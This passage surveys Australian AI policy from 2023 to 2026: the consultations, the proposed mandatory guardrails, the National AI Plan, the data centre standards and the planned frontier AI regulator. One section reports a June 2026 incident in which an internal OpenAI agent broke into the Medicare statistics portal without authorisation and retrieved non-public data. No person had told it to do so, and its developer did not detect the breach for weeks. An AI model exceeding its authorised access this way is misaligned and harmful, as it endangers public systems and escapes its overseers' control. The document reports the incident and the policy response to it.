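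Industry groups also preferred to build on existing law, through amendments or guidance from regulators, according to the interim response. Banks, insurers and makers of medical devices already answered to specialist regulators, and a separate AI law could give them two sets of duties for the same product. In insurance, for example, Insurtech Australia's members were already using AI, or exploring its use, in fraud detection, pricing, policy generation and claims, according to its *Submission to Discussion Paper* (2023). However, HSF Kramer (2023) found "a divergence of views" among the AI businesses that responded.

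According to the interim response, consumer and academic groups were more likely than industry to want new laws or a dedicated AI act. Some of the best-argued submissions don't fit that pattern. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil liberties group, opposed a new AI law. Gradient wanted existing law for most uses and new law for frontier models. The Human Technology Institute (2023), at the University of Technology Sydney, recommended technology-neutral law as the default, but also an AI Commissioner and an Australian AI Act.

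### Reception of the rapid response report

Journalists and lawyers mostly treated the report as a companion to the discussion paper. SmartCompany introduced the two together as partly about the danger of Australia falling behind. Mallesons set out the report's three categories of risk and used them to argue for flexible regulation.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, welcomed the report more fully. In *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?*, he called both documents important and highlighted the report's warnings about lost jobs, misinformation and the concentration of wealth. He disclosed that he had been one of the report's external reviewers.

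Walsh criticised the government. He thought the biggest risk was that Australia would miss the opportunity, and pointed out that Britain had just announced another £1 billion for AI. In his statement on the two papers, Husic had promoted A$41 million for responsible AI. The difference is large even allowing for Britain's larger population, and it supports the report's finding that Australia's capacity was weak.

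Other favourable responses came from people close to the work. ATSE, one of the academies that supplied experts, used the report in its *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI practices Discussion Paper consultation* (2023) and called it "ATSE's report". ADM+S, a centre whose directors had helped to lead the work, endorsed the process behind the report by suggesting that the government call on the learned academies more regularly to keep up with research on AI.

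## What did the government decide after the consultation?

The government first moved towards binding rules for high-risk uses of AI, then dropped them in December 2025. In 2026 it returned to legislation, this time covering large data centres and the companies that build frontier models. It plans to put the new rules to parliament in 2027, so none of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

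### The interim response

The Australian Government published its interim response on 17 January 2024, concluding that existing law "likely does not sufficiently address known risks" from AI. The main weakness was that most of the relevant laws give people a remedy after something has gone wrong, whereas many submitters wanted "ex-ante" rules, which aim to prevent harm before anyone uses a system. Submitters had also identified at least ten areas of law that might need updating. For example, it was uncertain whether someone who makes a deepfake could be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct.

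The government agreed only to "consider" mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, and it left open whether to put them in existing laws or a new one. It would also consider specific duties for frontier models, since companies can build overseas models into products Australians use. Low-risk uses could continue largely as before.

As immediate steps, the government would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and on options for labelling and watermarking AI-generated material, and would appoint a temporary group of experts to advise on the guardrails. Kimberlee Weatherall, who had contributed to the rapid response report, joined that group.

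In the interim response, officials sorted the risks into technical, domain-specific, systemic, unpredictable and unforeseen ones. The first three categories closely match those Bell and colleagues had used in the Rapid Response Report. This does not prove that officials took them from the report, because they presented the list as their own sorting of the submissions, and such categories are common in AI policy.

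The interim response drew more clearly on a later submission by some of the report's authors than on the report itself. The government credited ADM+S, the research centre that Burgess and Thomas helped to direct, as a source for its diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's life.

### The guardrails of September 2024

On 5 September 2024 the government released the voluntary standard and a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails. Nine of the ten guardrails were the same in both, so a business that adopted the standard early would have been largely ready for the law.

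In the proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that Australia had few rules for the development of AI, although it had such rules for gene and nuclear technology. It also argued that regulation would help businesses, because low public trust was slowing their adoption of AI.

An AI system could count as high-risk in two ways. The first depended on its intended or foreseeable use. A company would have to consider possible harm to:

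- people's human rights
- their physical or mental health or safety
- their legal position, or something of similar importance to them
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. This was much broader than the test for the top tier in the 2023 draft.

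The second way covered general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all these models because nobody can foresee all their uses. This dealt with the gap critics of the 2023 draft had found.

The ten mandatory guardrails would have required companies to:

1. set up and publish a process for who is accountable
2. identify and reduce risks
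3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that people can control the system or intervene
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI, AI-made decisions or AI-generated content
7. give affected people a way to challenge an outcome
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
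10. complete a "conformity assessment", which shows that the system complies

The voluntary standard had a different tenth item, which asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect.

### How the proposals would have applied to a hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. The program might mark down women who have taken time off to raise children. That could infringe their right to equal treatment, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. A large chain might also reject thousands of applicants this way. The program would therefore very likely have been high-risk.

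Under the 2023 draft the answer was less clear, since a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere and the harm might look reversible.

The software company would have had to check its training data, test whether the rankings treated groups of applicants fairly, complete the conformity assessment and tell the supermarket about the program's known limits. The supermarket would have had to tell applicants that it was using AI, let a manager overrule the rankings, give applicants a way to challenge a rejection and keep watching for problems. Both companies would have had to keep records.

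The department offered three ways to turn these duties into law:

- **Domain-specific:** Parliament would add the guardrails to existing laws, such as those on discrimination and employment. Regulators would be working in fields they knew, but a use of AI that fell between two laws could escape.
- **Framework:** One new law would define the terms and guardrails, and amendments to existing laws would let current regulators enforce them. The definitions would be consistent, but regulators' powers would still depend on those other laws.
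- **Whole-of-economy:** An Australian AI Act would apply the guardrails directly across the economy. It would leave the fewest gaps, but it could duplicate duties in industries that already had their own regulators.

### The Senate inquiry and the Productivity Commission

The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Labor's Tony Sheldon, reported on 26 November 2024. The majority recommended the strongest option, a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy. It wanted the law to combine general principles with a list of specific high-risk uses, to give companies more certainty. The list would include general-purpose models, such as LLMs, and uses that affect people's rights at work.

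Coalition senators dissented. They agreed that AI threatened cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions, but did not want rules that would hold back new jobs and productivity growth. The two sides disagreed more about how much a broad law would harm the economy than about whether AI was dangerous.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made a more detailed case against the guardrails in an interim report in August 2025. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that poorly designed regulation could reduce that gain. It argued that existing law covered many of the harms, so the government should first finish reviewing that law for gaps. The Commission said the government should use AI-specific rules only as a last resort and should pause work on the mandatory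 guardrails until the reviews were complete.

The commission was right that AI rarely creates a completely new kind of wrong. Rejecting a woman because she has children can be unlawful whether a manager or a program does it. But discrimination law depends largely on people making complaints, and an applicant is unlikely to complain about a program she doesn't know about. The duties to inform people, keep records and allow challenges would have made the existing law easier to use. The commission's argument therefore supports adding duties to existing laws better than it supports having no new duties.

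Husic lost the industry and science portfolio in May 2025. From the backbench he called for an economy-wide AI Act, but his successor, Tim Ayres, did not pursue one.

### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan relied on existing, mostly technology-neutral laws and left out the mandatory guardrails. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim as protection that is "proportionate, targeted and responsive", with new laws "where needed".

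The plan went further than the commission had asked. The commission wanted a pause until the reviews were finished, which would have kept the guardrails on the agenda, but the plan set no date for returning to them. This was also a sharp change from the department's position in September 2024, when it wrote that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

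The voluntary standard had already changed in October 2025, when the government's National AI Centre published new guidance that condensed its ten guardrails into six practices. The main new safety measure was an AI Safety Institute inside the department, which the government had announced a week before the plan. The institute would test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but would have no power to punish companies.

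### July 2026: standards for data centres

The government returned to legislation within eight months. On 15 July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in *AI in Australia's interests* mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" and an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to implement them. They expected to legislate early in 2027.

The standards were mainly about data centres. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their power use when the grid needed it and use water as efficiently as possible. The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that the government would also treat AI as an urgent priority for defence and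 national security.

Their stated reason was the national interest. Albanese wanted Australia to shape the future "rather than letting the future of AI shape us", and the ministers argued that a single set of rules would speed up approvals for investors. The reasoning in 2024 had instead started from the harm AI could do to individuals.

The government put protections for individuals into separate laws. According to the Attorney-General's Department, its priorities included further privacy reform and a "digital duty of care", which would make AI companies responsible for building in safety. The government would also examine how consumer law deals with problems such as shops using surveillance to set prices.

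The standards included frontier models before or around the time the Medicare breach became public. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that a September consultation paper covered data centres with a capacity of 30 megawatts or more and set safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting. The breach then gave the government a reason to go much further.

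### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

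OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time, it found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

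The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, and Albanese himself called the direct implications minor. The slow response caused much of the anger:

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI recorded the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public | At least 29 days |
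| 10 September to 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 9 days |

The agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. Albanese disclosed the breach later that month while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes it as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent getting into a government website without a human telling it to. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its handling of it.

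### November 2026: a regulator for frontier AI

On 10 November Albanese announced that the coming law would also set safety and security standards for frontier companies, with a new regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce serious risks from their models
- notify the government quickly of incidents
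- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as the standards change

This list is from So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026), which describes the regulator as already established, although it was still only planned. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) makes this clear and adds that the government had not yet given details of the penalties. Incidents would include "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

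The same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach and accepted all of them. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

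The proposal responds to a real problem, because hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. It was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said a company should never be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded". But the government accepted only a recommendation to consider options for the criminal law, so it has not committed to this offence. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

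The three sets of proposals differ most in whom they would bind:

| | Guardrails, September 2024 | Data centre standards, July 2026 | Frontier standards, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they would bind | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Operators of large data centres | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main requirements | Risk management, testing, human oversight, notice to users, a way to challenge outcomes | New power supply, full connection costs, efficient use of water | Security, independent assessment, incident reporting, a published safety framework |
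| Legal status in December 2026 | Dropped in December 2025 | Planned for legislation in 2027 | Planned for legislation in 2027, penalties undecided |

The proposals no longer cover the supermarket's use of its hiring tool. Even if the tool runs on a frontier model, the November standards would bind the company that built the model, and would not require the supermarket to tell applicants about the tool or let them challenge its rankings. A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026, when, according to Neely, organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Having a manager review the rankings would not exempt the supermarket from this duty, but a line in a privacy policy protects applicants much less than a right to challenge the result.

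The November standards are better suited to incidents like the Medicare breach. A duty to report quickly could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email, but it would have done little to shorten the 54 days before that unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents more closely. Because the standards would apply to companies operating in Australia, a foreign developer with no business there could cause a similar breach and be hard to hold accountable.

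### Who will test the models?

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age. Its budget is A$29.4 million over four years. The ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* calls the institute a critical step but asks whether that is enough money. It compares the budget with about A$460 million for Britain's equivalent in a 2025 spending review, A$50 million over five years in Canada and A$11 million a year in Singapore. Australia's budget averages about A$7.4 million a year, less than Singapore's, although Australia has more than four times as many people.

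In 2023, Weatherall and her ADM+S colleagues called for companies to face consequences. The November plan would partly meet that call because the new regulator could impose penalties, but fines paid to the government would not give a remedy to people harmed by AI.

In 2023, Walsh criticised the gap between Australian and British spending as a missed opportunity. The gap now matters for safety as well, because a regulator cannot judge a frontier model without people who know how to test it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, made the same point about the November plan when its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

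Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing power companies use for training, and said Australia's copyright licensing arrangements were the main barrier. That could put the regulator's supporters in conflict with the artists and journalists whose work the government promised in July to protect.
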